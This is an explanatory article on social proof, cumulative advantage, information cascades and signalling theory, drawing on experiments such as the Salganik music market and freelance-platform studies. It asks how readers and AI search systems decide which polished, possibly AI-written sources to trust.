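# Social proof, cumulative advantage and track records: how people and AI systems choose which AI-assisted sources to trust

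## What do social proof, cumulative advantage and track record mean?

Deciding whom to believe is an old problem in philosophy and sociology. Generative AI has made part of it harder, because language models can write fluent, orderly, well-referenced text on almost any subject at almost no cost. A polished page is now weaker evidence that someone took care over it. Human readers and the AI systems that search the web for them also use the remaining cues, such as how popular a source is, whether its name is familiar, how people rate it and how often it was right before.

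Someone with an old, draughty house wants to know whether a heat pump would lower the heating bill. A search turns up ten pages, all clear, with headings, figures and a list of references. The estimated saving is several hundred pounds a year on six of them and roughly nothing on three, and on the last the author expects the bill to rise. The reader is not a heating engineer. If the reader instead asks an AI search system, a language model that looks up web pages and writes one answer citing some of them, the system faces the same ten pages and has to favour some over others.

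A *source* is a person, outlet, website, account or AI system whose claims others may believe, such as a plumber's blog or a chatbot. An *AI-assisted source* uses AI for some or all of its writing, research or answers. Readers often cannot tell which sources do.

*Polish* means the surface qualities of a text, such as fluency, structure, a confident tone and references. A page with twelve footnotes has polish even if nobody consulted the works it cites.

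*Social proof* means taking other people's choices or approval as evidence that something is good or true. For example, a reader might believe a page with 4,000 shares over one with nine because more people shared it.

*Cumulative advantage* is a process in which being ahead raises the chance of getting further ahead, regardless of merit. Suppose a website ranks ten pages by number of shares. A page that happens to get a few early shares goes to the top, where more people read it and some of them share it too.

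A *track record* shows how accurate a source's past claims turned out to be. If one of the ten sites had forecast the savings for 200 houses, and a year later meters showed savings within 10% of the forecast in 150 of them, that would be a track record. Fifteen years of publishing would not be a track record if nobody had checked the site's claims.

### Merton, Price and a measure of inequality

The idea of cumulative advantage comes from the sociology of science. Robert K. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly brought up how the world gives credit. One physicist said, "It tends to give the credit to [already] famous people." Readers of a paper signed by a famous scientist and an unknown one remember the famous name, and when two scientists reach the same result separately,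 the better-known one usually gets the recognition. Early in his career, one laureate watched a famous physicist take the credit for something he had also worked out. Later, once famous himself, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much are given more and those who have little lose even that. He thought the testimony had some value because it came from people who had benefited from the effect. But we cannot tell from interviews how good the unknown scientists' work was, or how much of the extra credit the famous ones had earned.

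Besides unfair credit, Merton described how a famous name attracts readers to work they would otherwise miss. Studies of reading habits at the time found that any one chemist read about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and one Nobel laureate worried that nobody would read a student's paper if he left his own name off it. Relying on known names is therefore unfair to unknown authors, but it helps readers who have far too much to read. The reader with ten pages on heat pumps is in much the same position.

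Derek de Solla Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) models cumulative advantage mathematically, starting from the idea that a much-cited paper is more likely to gain another citation than a little-cited one. In the model, an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back. Drawing red counts as a success, such as a citation, and adds another red ball. Drawing black counts as a failure and changes nothing. The chance of success is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 after one success, 3/4 after two, and (1+n)/(2+n) after n successes.

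If we play 1,000 of these urns, each until its first failure, on average 1,000/(n+1) of them reach at least n successes. About 500 have no successes, about ten reach at least 99, and about five reach at least 199. These differences arise even though the urns start out identical and nothing in the game represents quality.

Price's rule rewards success without punishing failure, unlike the Gospel's. In an older urn scheme by the mathematician George Pólya, drawing a black ball represents failure and adds another black ball, which makes failure more likely on the next draw. Price argued that most of his data did not require this, since nothing happens to a paper when nobody cites it. His full model, in which new papers keep arriving, predicts that in a one-year citation index the number of papers with n citations falls off roughly as 1/n³. He measured an exponent of 3.2.

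That is a good fit, but it does not explain why some papers are cited more than others. Citations would also be lopsided if a few papers were much better than the rest, and Price said that his formulas hold for a cumulative advantage process whatever its cause. Researchers have since applied the term "cumulative advantage" to education, careers and family fortunes. DiPrete and Eirich reviewed that literature and found that sociologists use the term in several senses.

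The usual measure of how lopsided an outcome is, in citations, downloads or incomes, is the *Gini coefficient*. For S items with shares m, the formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S Σₖ mₖ)

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) applied this version to song downloads in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. It is the sum of the absolute differences between all pairs of items, counting each pair twice, divided by twice the product of the number of items and their total.

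Say four pages have 40, 30, 20 and 10 citations. The differences between the six pairs of pages are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 100, or 200 if each pair is counted twice. Dividing 200 by 800 (2 × 4 pages × 100 total citations) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

| Citations to four pages | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.25 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.45 |
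| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |

With this formula, the maximum for S items is 1 − 1/S, or 0.75 for four pages and 0.98 for 48 songs, although writers often describe the scale as running from 0 to 1. The coefficient also depends heavily on which items are counted. Adding four pages with no citations to the 40, 30, 20 and 10 above raises it from 0.25 to 0.625, without changing any existing page's citations. It doesn't measure quality, so 70, 10, 10 and 10 give 0.45 whether the page with 70 is the best of the four or the worst.

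### Three kinds of evidence about a source

The reader with the ten pages can look at the content, what other people think of the source, and how its past claims turned out.

The most direct evidence of a source's reliability is its content, such as whether its calculations follow and its references support its figures. Readers who can check these things need little else, but most cannot. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) discusses this problem in *Experts*, where a layperson hears two apparent experts contradict each other and lacks the knowledge to judge between them. Polished writing used to give laypeople some help, and how much it still helps now that AI can easily produce it is an empirical question.

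Track records partly solve this problem, because a reader can compare a forecast with a heating bill without knowing anything about heat pumps. But this only works if the source made claims that turned out clearly true or false, somebody recorded all of them in advance, including those that turned out wrong, and the old questions resemble the new one. Forecasts given as probabilities also need a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to someone who reports their true probability. Most web pages have no such record.

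So people fall back on what others think, and whether that is sensible depends mostly on how the others made up their minds. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and ten judges are each right 60 percent of the time. If all ten judge independently and agree, each verdict multiplies the odds that they are right by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which brings the odds to about 58 to 1, or a 98 percent chance. If instead the first judge decided and the other nine copied, there is only one independent verdict, and the chance is 60 percent. Even a seven-to-three split among independent judges is much better evidence than that, since it gives the majority an 84 percent chance of being right.

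In an information cascade, each person rationally ignores their own evidence and follows those who went before, so the number of people who end up making the same choice looks like a count of independent verdicts. To avoid this problem, Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among listeners who could not see what anyone else had downloaded.

Judges can also fail to be independent without seeing each other's choices. The six pages that promise large savings may all rewrite one manufacturer's press release. Authors who draft with the same language model may repeat the same mistake. Ten readers who each judge by polish will all be misled by the same well-made page. Independence also only helps if the judges do better than chance, since combining random guesses doesn't make them more reliable. A share count shows none of this. A reader would need to know whether the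 people who shared a page had evidence of their own, such as a year of bills from their own heat pump, and whether they made up their minds before they saw the count.

### How an AI search system picks its sources

An AI search system goes through roughly these steps.

1. It decides whether to search at all. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for its Claude models, gives the rule of thumb: Claude searches for information that is current or changing, and answers directly on established facts.
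2. It writes search queries, usually several. Google calls this query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, its example queries include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".
3. It retrieves pages that match the queries, in a ranked list. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system may read the first results and then send more specific queries.
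4. It selects a few of the retrieved pages to rely on.
5. It writes one answer and attaches citations. OpenAI warns that these can be wrong, and advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer.

For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about home internet service in the US, 13 times each, to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model with a web search tool. They recorded its search queries and the pages it retrieved as well as its answers. For each question, the system wrote about four queries, consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. All 22,315 links it cited came from its own search results. It cited 44 percent of the pages at the top of its ranking and 3.5 percent of those in places 11 to 20. Merton used the phrase "the 41st chair" for the position of people left out because the number of places is fixed, as Descartes, Molière and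 Proust were by the French Academy's 40 seats. An AI answer with room for three citations can leave out good pages in the same way.

The system also has *model memory*, which is what the language model learned in training, as opposed to the pages it looks up for a question. The system uses this memory at nearly every step.

When an AI system can choose whether to search, it can answer from memory without using the web at all. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked several systems for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. GPT-4o with an optional search tool ran no searches and got every one right. Google's AI Overviews drew on about six pages per question but gave Atlanta as the capital of the country Georgia. When asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, the same GPT-4o setup answered that he was alive,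 because news of his death came after its training. In the tests for *From Crawled to Published* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, free to search or not, gave 17 percent of its substantive answers from memory with no citation. That share depends heavily on the questions, since some test sets covered general knowledge and others the finances of tiny companies.

When the system does search, memory affects both what it looks for and which sites it cites. Chen and Koudas first asked the model, with search switched off, which brands and websites it would recommend for each question. If it named a brand there, it later included that brand in its search queries 67 percent of the time, against 11 percent otherwise. A website that the model had named had 1.6 times the odds of being cited compared with other sites at the same rank. When the finished answers mentioned a brand that the user had not named,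 46 percent of the time no cited page contained the brand's name, so a reader could not trace those mentions through the citations.

These are associations, measured on one small model and on shopping questions, and well-known brands differ from obscure ones in many ways besides being in a model's memory. A model's impression of a brand comes from text that people wrote about it, so it resembles social proof more than a track record, and we can't tell from it how many of those people had formed their own view.

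## How much of popularity comes from quality, and how much from an early lead?

You can't tell from a share count whether a page is good or just had a lucky start. Studying a popular page doesn't settle the question, because its rise happened only once. So researchers have built simple models of copying and run experiments that repeat the same situation several times or assign early leads at random.

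### The information cascade

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, model people who decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. Suppose homeowners decide in turn whether to trust a website's savings forecasts. Before anyone checks, the site is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Each owner privately does a quick check that gives the right answer two times in three. An owner whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

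The first owner follows their own check, so the second can tell its result from the first owner's choice. If the second owner's check agrees, they make the same choice. If it doesn't, the evidence is tied and they flip a coin.

Now suppose both trusted the site, and the third owner's check comes out badly. The first owner's choice reveals a good check, which makes the odds 2 to 1 that the site is reliable. The second owner's choice is weaker evidence, since it may have come from a coin toss. The second owner would trust a reliable site 5/6 of the time and an unreliable one 2/3 of the time, so this choice multiplies the odds by 5/4, to 2.5 to 1. The third owner's bad check halves them to 1.25 to 1, which still favours the site, so the third owner trusts it. A good check would have led to the same choice, so the fourth owner learns nothing from the third's choice and reasons exactly as the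 third did, as does everybody after that.

If the first two owners disagree, their choices cancel out and the third and fourth owners start afresh. For a site that really is reliable, the first two owners

- both trust it with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9,
- both distrust it with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9,
- disagree with probability 2/9.

Sooner or later some pair agrees, and the chance that the pair is wrong is 2/9 divided by 7/9, or 2/7. So about 29 percent of the time, everyone after that pair distrusts a reliable site. An owner who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33 percent of the time, so ten thousand people in a queue do barely better than one person alone. If 101 owners published the results of their checks and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

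For checks that are right with probability p, the chance of ending in the right cascade is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

With p = 0.9 the crowd is still wrong 6 percent of the time.

Cascades are also fragile. The odds that the site is trustworthy stay at 2.5 to 1 whether two people or ten thousand have followed the cascade, and everyone in the queue can work that out. If somebody publishes one check with a bad result, the next owner whose own check is also bad has odds of 0.625 to 1 and stops trusting the site. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why fads collapse quickly.

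### The Pólya urn

In a cascade the better option has an advantage, but the Pólya urn gives no advantage to quality. Like Price's urn, it starts with one red ball and one black ball, but drawing either colour adds another ball of that colour. If the colours stand for two equally good pages, each new reader picks a page with a probability equal to its current share of the balls.

After four readers, the red page may have gained 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them, each with probability 1/5. After n readers, each possible count has probability 1/(n + 1). The red page's share gradually settles down, because one more reader hardly changes it when there have already been a thousand, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

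Early draws have a lasting effect. The page that gets the first reader ends up with the majority three times out of four, and a page that gets eight of the first ten readers does so 97 percent of the time. Someone who saw only a final split of, say, 80 to 20 would naturally think the leading page was much better.

In the urn model, each reader picks a page with a probability in proportion to its count, so a page with 70 percent of the balls has a 70 percent chance of being picked next. We need an experiment to find out how closely real people follow a count.

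### Eight runs of one music market

The best-known experiment is the music market of Salganik and colleagues. They built a website where 14,341 people, most recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs, rate them from one to five stars and download them. To find unknown songs, they drew bands at random from the paying members of a music hosting site, dropped those that toured widely or had many page views, and showed the list to a student radio DJ and a music editor, neither of whom recognised any of the bands.

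The site randomly assigned about a fifth of visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, the same songs and the same kind of visitor, so any differences between the worlds at the end had to come from chance and copying.

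In the first of two experiments, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, with 7,192 people, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. To measure unpredictability, they calculated each song's share of all downloads in each world and averaged the differences between all 28 pairs of worlds. With only three worlds, a song with 5 percent of downloads in one and 2 percent in the other two would score 2 percentage points, the average of 3, 3 and 0. The unpredictability of the market is the average score of all 48 songs. Two crowds differ a little even when nobody copies, so the researchers split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and used the average difference between the halves as the baseline.

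In both experiments, song popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and the worlds differed from each other by more than the baseline. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the page ranked songs by downloads. The comparison between experiments is a little less clean than the others because the second crowd was 74 percent female, against 36 percent in the first, and the layout changed along with the ranking.

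Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market share, since a good song might do fairly well in one world and extremely well in another. Middling songs varied most in rank.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and separated the choice of what to listen to from the choice of what to download. The download counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Half of all visitors listened to no more than one song, so their choice of what to click mattered a great deal. Researchers have since rerun the music market with AI agents as the listeners.

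### A ranking turned upside down

If popularity leads to more popularity, a false ranking might become true. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested this with 12,207 participants. In two of the experiment's worlds, the researchers let song downloads build up and then inverted the counts. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on.

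Over time the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Visitors who started at the top of the list now heard the worst songs first, and presumably many of them left.

### Random votes, donations and awards

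Listeners in an artificial market have little at stake, so other researchers gave out small advantages at random on real websites. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran such an experiment on a site where users post links and vote comments up or down. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, they gave each of more than 100,000 new comments a single up-vote, a single down-vote or nothing.

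One up-vote made later positive votes 32 percent more likely and raised the comment's final score by 25 percent on average. One down-vote had no lasting effect. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people voted the comment down too, while others thought it had been treated unfairly and voted it up, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out. Both kinds of vote drew more voters to the comment, and voters on that site tended to be positive.

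The asymmetry may be specific to that site. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports similar experiments on social media in which a random up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11 percent but did not raise those of comments. A random down-vote lowered scores by 5 percent for posts and 37 percent for comments.

In 2014 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues published *Field Experiments of Success-Breeds-Success Dynamics*, which covers four sites:

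- On Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects, they picked 200 new projects without funding and donated to 100 of them.
- On Epinions, which paid reviewers according to how helpful readers found them, they took 305 new reviews that they considered very helpful and gave some of them that rating.
- On Wikipedia they gave an award to some of 521 editors, all from the most productive 1 percent.
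- On the petition site Change.org they added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions.

University College London's release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), gives these results.

| Site | What the researchers counted | Without the boost | With the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | projects that drew a later donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | reviews that readers rated "very helpful" within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
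| Wikipedia | editors who received an award from others within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | petitions that drew at least one more signature | 52% | 66% |

The gaps lasted as long as the researchers tracked them. According to the paper's figures, quoted by Healy (2014) in *Success Breeds Success Up to a Point*, boosted Kickstarter projects went on to receive 2.49 donations on average, excluding the researchers' own, while the others received 1.11. Boosted reviews received 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the others. People who buy fake reviews rely on this kind of effect.

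The petition result was the weakest of the four. Petitions averaged 2.32 later signatures with the boost and 1.74 without, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.079). To test the effect further, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, wrote 400 petitions about economic inequality, one for each combination of 50 US states, four tax proposals and two ways of arguing for them. Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it. None of these numbers was high enough to put a petition on the site's "popular" list, so any effect had to come from people seeing the number.

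The petitions gained about four outside signatures each, mostly from people who signed many of them, including one who signed 321. Without these repeat signers, the average gains were 0.47, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81 signatures, from the lowest starting number to the highest. The effect is statistically significant (p = 0.005), but it amounts to about one more signature for every 150 starting signatures. The relative difference between 0.47 and 0.81 is large, and the effect might look different on a popular petition, but van de Rijt and colleagues think it is too small to decide which petitions succeed. They expect stronger effects where a high count also brings more viewers, or where the earlier signers are friends.

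### Does the better option catch up?

These experiments show that an early lead helps, but there is decent evidence that it usually can't keep a worse option ahead for good.

Bigger boosts bring diminishing returns. In a second Kickstarter experiment, the researchers gave projects no donation, one donation, or four donations of the same size. Further donors then backed 32, 74 and 87 percent of the projects, respectively, though the difference between one and four donations could be due to chance. The donations had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goal.

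van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives a simple condition for a worse option A to stay ahead of a better one B. The chance that the next person chooses A must be at least as high as A's share of the choices so far. The Pólya urn sits exactly on this line, because there the chance equals the share. If people follow the count less closely than that, each new group picks A less often than the previous count would suggest, and A's share shrinks.

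In his example, only 15 percent of people would choose option A on their own, but A happens to get 95 percent of the early choices. If newcomers go halfway between their own preferences and A's current share, 55 percent of them choose A. Once there are as many newcomers as early choosers, A's overall share has fallen to 75 percent. The next group sees that share, and 45 percent of them choose A. In the long run, A's share falls to 15 percent.

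Reaching the long-run share can take a very long time, though. With newcomers who give the count half the weight, A's excess over 15 percent halves each time the total number of choices quadruples. If they give the count nine-tenths of the weight, the total has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the excess. An option could be recovering and still be behind for as long as anyone cares about it. Van de Rijt accepts that people could profit by manipulating counts during the delay.

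He then reanalysed six earlier studies, and in all of them people followed the count too loosely for a false lead to last. In one of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s, people said which of three lines matched another. When everyone before them gave the same wrong answer, 37 percent went along with it. When one person before them gave the right answer, 9 percent gave the wrong one. In a later laboratory test of the cascade model, people guessed which of two urns a ball came from after seeing everyone's earlier guesses. When about 90 percent of the earlier guesses were wrong, people guessed wrong 77 percent of the time, and when 64 percent were wrong, they guessed wrong 57 percent of the time. People trusted their own evidence more than the model's rational agents do, which kept the cascade from lasting.

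Song rankings in the music market also moved closer to quality over time. Van de Rijt split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half, and compared the ranking of songs in each half with their ranking in the independent condition. In the first experiment, the average correlation over the eight worlds rose from 0.63 to 0.78, about as high as the 0.79 he would expect if nobody had copied. In the second, where the page listed the most downloaded songs first, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66 against a benchmark of 0.75, and in one world it fell. Van de Rijt describes the correction as close to complete, which is fair for the first experiment but less so for the second, which looks more like a search page.

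In the inverted music market, 20 of the 24 swaps put a worse song ahead of a better one, and in all 20 the better song then gained ground. Among the later visitors, the best song was ahead of the worst again, by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other. This is consistent with Salganik and Watts's finding that most false leads became real, because a promoted song can gain many extra downloads while its lead slowly shrinks. The experiment ended too early to show how far the leads would shrink.

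Van de Rijt ran a longer experiment, with 5,068 people and seven choices between two options, such as wallpapers, pieces of music, presidential candidates or environmental policies. When people saw no vote counts, between 31 and 41 percent chose the less popular option of each pair. He then gave that option a false lead of at least 100 votes to 9, or about 93 percent of the votes. The first 100 people to see the false counts chose it about half the time, the next 100 somewhat less, and after that most people chose the other one. In all seven cases, the option that was more popular without counts ended up ahead.

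That is strong evidence against lasting false leads under the conditions he tested. Everyone saw both options side by side and had to pick one, and more than 3,000 people chose after a false lead of about 100 votes. Most web pages get far fewer fresh judgments.

The results changed when popularity also decided which options people saw. In another version, the site picked two earlier participants at random and offered only the options they had chosen, so a newcomer had no choice if both had chosen the same one. It follows from this rule that A's share grows towards 100 percent if more than half of the people who get a choice pick A, and shrinks towards zero otherwise. The false counts pushed that proportion above half in two of the seven cases, the candidates (54 percent) and the environmental policies (55 percent), and in those two the worse option locked in.

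A ranked list of sources is a milder form of the same restriction. In the test of AI search described earlier, the system rarely cited pages below the top ten, so a good page ranked 15th has much less chance of winning people over than a good song did in van de Rijt's experiments.

Even when people can see both options, an early lead can lock in if the options are close in quality. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) reports tests on matters of both fact and taste, in which a slim majority alone influenced what people chose. If 45 percent of people would choose A on their own, and a narrow lead adds ten percentage points, then 55 percent choose A once it gets ahead, so it tends to stay ahead. If only 35 percent would choose A on their own, the same boost brings it to just 45 percent, and it tends to lose the lead. In the experiments, early leads locked in when the majority's influence was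 larger than the difference in quality, and disappeared when it was smaller. Popularity should therefore separate good options from bad ones reasonably well, but rank nearly equal options much less reliably.

All of this treats people's own preferences as fixed. Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025), in *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, used Spotify data and simulations to study what can happen when preferences change. Other people's listening can widen the range of music someone chooses from, and the group may then make choices that nobody could have predicted from its members' original tastes. If that happens, there is no fixed ranking for popularity to return to.

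### What popularity does to the next thing people make

The music market had the same 48 songs throughout, but on the web, writers also see what is popular and produce more of it. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, studied this with 1,008 people who drew black-and-white pictures on a 16-by-16 grid. Each participant saw the 12 latest pictures in a series, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 squares, and added the result to the series, aiming to make a picture that later participants would pick. The 128 series ran for 60 rounds each, in pairs that began with the same picture. In one series of each pair, participants could see how often others had picked each picture.

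Showing these numbers made the pictures in a series more alike and success more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69, against 0.61 without them. People made smaller changes to the picture they picked, and were more likely to extend an existing pattern and less likely to turn the picture into something new. Picks of popular pictures mostly replaced picks that had looked random, while picks based on the pictures' own merits were about as common as without the numbers.

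Separate raters found that, for most of the experiment, the pictures from the series with visible numbers were less beautiful and less creative. The gap narrowed over the last dozen rounds and may have reversed, though that could be chance (p = 0.14). Gautheron and colleagues suggest that bold changes help while the pictures are still poor but mostly make good pictures worse, so a habit of small changes would help more later on. A simple simulation gives the same pattern, but confirming it would have taken a longer experiment.

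### Songs can't be wrong, but sources can

In all the work on self-correction, the better option is the one that most people choose when they can't see what others chose. That definition is sensible for songs, but a source needs to be true, and van de Rijt notes that the better option in this sense need not be truer. Suppose 65 percent of homeowners, each reading alone, would believe the page that promises savings of several hundred pounds a year, because it is clear and confident. A crowd that corrects itself perfectly will put that page at the top even if the forecast is wrong.

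Some of the experiments did have right answers, including Asch's line test and a visual puzzle among van de Rijt's seven choices. The false lead on the puzzle disappeared, as it did elsewhere, but 69 percent of people solved the puzzle without help. The crowd returned to the right answer because most of its members could find it on their own, which readers of ten pages about heat pumps can't do.

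Songs are also easy to judge. Listeners know within minutes whether they like one, and in the music market the counts stopped influencing them at that point. Readers of a savings forecast learn whether it was right only from the heating bills a year later, if at all. Early leads may therefore last longer among sources than among songs, although none of these experiments tested that.

In one way, judgments of fact are easier to pool than judgments of taste. *Beyond the Stars* (2026) reports a model and an experiment on product ratings. Average ratings can help when people agree on which products are better, but may fail when tastes differ, because they mix the experiences of people who need different things, and the first reviewers' tastes can influence everyone who comes later. Whether a forecast matched a house's bills doesn't depend on taste, so homeowners who had compared the forecasts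 with their own bills could pool their verdicts without that problem.

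## What does polished writing still reveal when AI can produce it cheaply?

Besides popularity, readers can judge a source by its writing. Before language models, a clear page with relevant references took hours to produce, and longer for someone who didn't understand heat pumps. Economists have a theory of when a feature like this is informative, and we can use it to work out fairly exactly what changes when AI does the writing.

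### Why a signal has to cost bad sources more

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) deals with employers who can't see in advance how good an applicant will be and have to judge by visible features. Applicants can't change some of these, such as their age. They can acquire others, such as education, by spending money, time and effort, and Spence calls these signals. Employers can use a signal to tell applicants apart only if better applicants need to spend less to acquire it. If everyone needs to spend the same, everyone facing the same wages makes the same choice.

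In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a less able worker y and a more able worker only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to anyone else. A less able worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*, against 1 without it, and so skips it if y* is above 1. A more able worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, and gets it if y* is below 2. The employer's rule sorts people correctly if

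1 < y* < 2

Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. It is informative only because less able workers don't find it worth the price. More generally, if b is the benefit of being taken for a good source, a signal separates good sources from bad ones when

cost to a good source < b < cost to a bad source

Suppose that looking reliable brings a heating website £500 of extra business. An engineer who has already done the calculations can write them up clearly in £200 worth of time. Someone who hasn't would need £800 worth of time to read up and draft a page that looks as good, so they don't bother. With a language model, either of them can produce the page for £5, so both publish it.

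Readers could respond by expecting more polish. If AI cut all costs in Spence's example to a tenth, the employer could sort people again by requiring between 10 and 20 units of education. But this only works while education still costs the more able workers less. If AI makes the cost the same for everybody, no standard works, because any standard worth meeting for one worker is worth meeting for all of them. Readers also can't keep raising the standard forever, because there is a limit to how polished a web page can get.

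In Spence's model, employers find out how good workers are some time after hiring them, and revise their beliefs. Readers of heating forecasts get this feedback late or never, so they may keep trusting polished writing for some time after it stops being informative.

### A worked example

Suppose half of all sources are careful and half are careless, and 90 percent of the careful ones and 30 percent of the careless ones publish polished pages. Out of 200 sources, 90 careful and 30 careless ones are polished, so 90 of the 120 polished sources, or 75 percent, are careful. Polish multiplies the odds that a source is careful by 0.9/0.3 = 3, from even to 3 to 1.

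Now suppose that AI raises the rates of polished writing to 95 percent for careful sources and 90 percent for others. Polish then multiplies the odds that a source is careful by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the odds were even to begin with, the chance that a polished page comes from a careful source is only 51 percent.

| | Polished among careful sources | Polished among careless sources | Chance that a polished page is from a careful source | Chance that an unpolished page is |
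|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| With AI | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

A reader who trusted only polished pages would have sorted 80 percent of the sources correctly before AI but 52.5 percent with it, barely better than chance. An unpolished page is still a bad sign, though a weaker one than before, and readers seldom see one because only 15 of the 200 sources now publish them.

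These percentages are invented. To measure how much the real ones have changed, researchers need a setting where they can observe the writing, the readers' decisions and the outcomes.

### Job applications

Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examines about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. The jobs attracted 2.7 million applications, each consisting of a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score every proposal from before ChatGPT, and a large sample of later ones, from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on whether the proposal showed that the worker had read and understood that particular job post.

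Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average price was about $149. In the spring and summer of 2024, the same difference was worth $14.85. The platform also gives workers a reputation score, based mostly on their past jobs and ratings. The value of a one standard deviation higher reputation score rose from $27.96 to $46.24 over the same period.

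Employers had good reason to change their minds. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores, and those hired with higher-scoring proposals more often finished the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals from this tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones workers spent longer on scored lower. By 2024, the score no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted this almost as well as before, but employers can't see that time.

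Galdin and Silbert split the score into evidence of engagement with the job post and more generic qualities, such as correct English, a professional tone and a mention of the right skills. Before AI, employers paid for the engagement and put no detectable value on the rest. AI mainly destroyed the evidence here that an applicant had spent two minutes thinking about the job.

To estimate the damage, the researchers modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals from the model. Employers in the model hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The total value of the market to workers and employers fell by only about 1 percent, partly because wages fell and workers no longer had to write proposals. The real market did not change quite that much, since a better proposal still had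 some value in 2024.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the arrival of the writing tool, using 5.8 million applications from eight months of 2023. They compared workers on the more expensive membership plans, who alone could use the tool, with other workers, before and after it arrived. Access to the tool made cover letters match the job posts better. The link between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent, starting in the first month, and weakened more among employers who had hired recently. The link between reputation and replies strengthened by 22 percent, but reputation counted no more than before when employers chose whom to hire from the workers they had talked to.

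The link between a good match and a reply weakened by 36 percent even for letters from workers who didn't use the tool. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers couldn't see which tools anyone had used, so they had reason to discount everyone's letters. Both studies use data from the same website, and the results might differ in a labour market with other ways to check applicants.

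*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad and co-authors, 2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in the standard parts of the letter, which recruiters cared less about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put a higher value on good letters that people had written themselves, but this helps applicants only if recruiters can identify those letters.

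### Scientific papers

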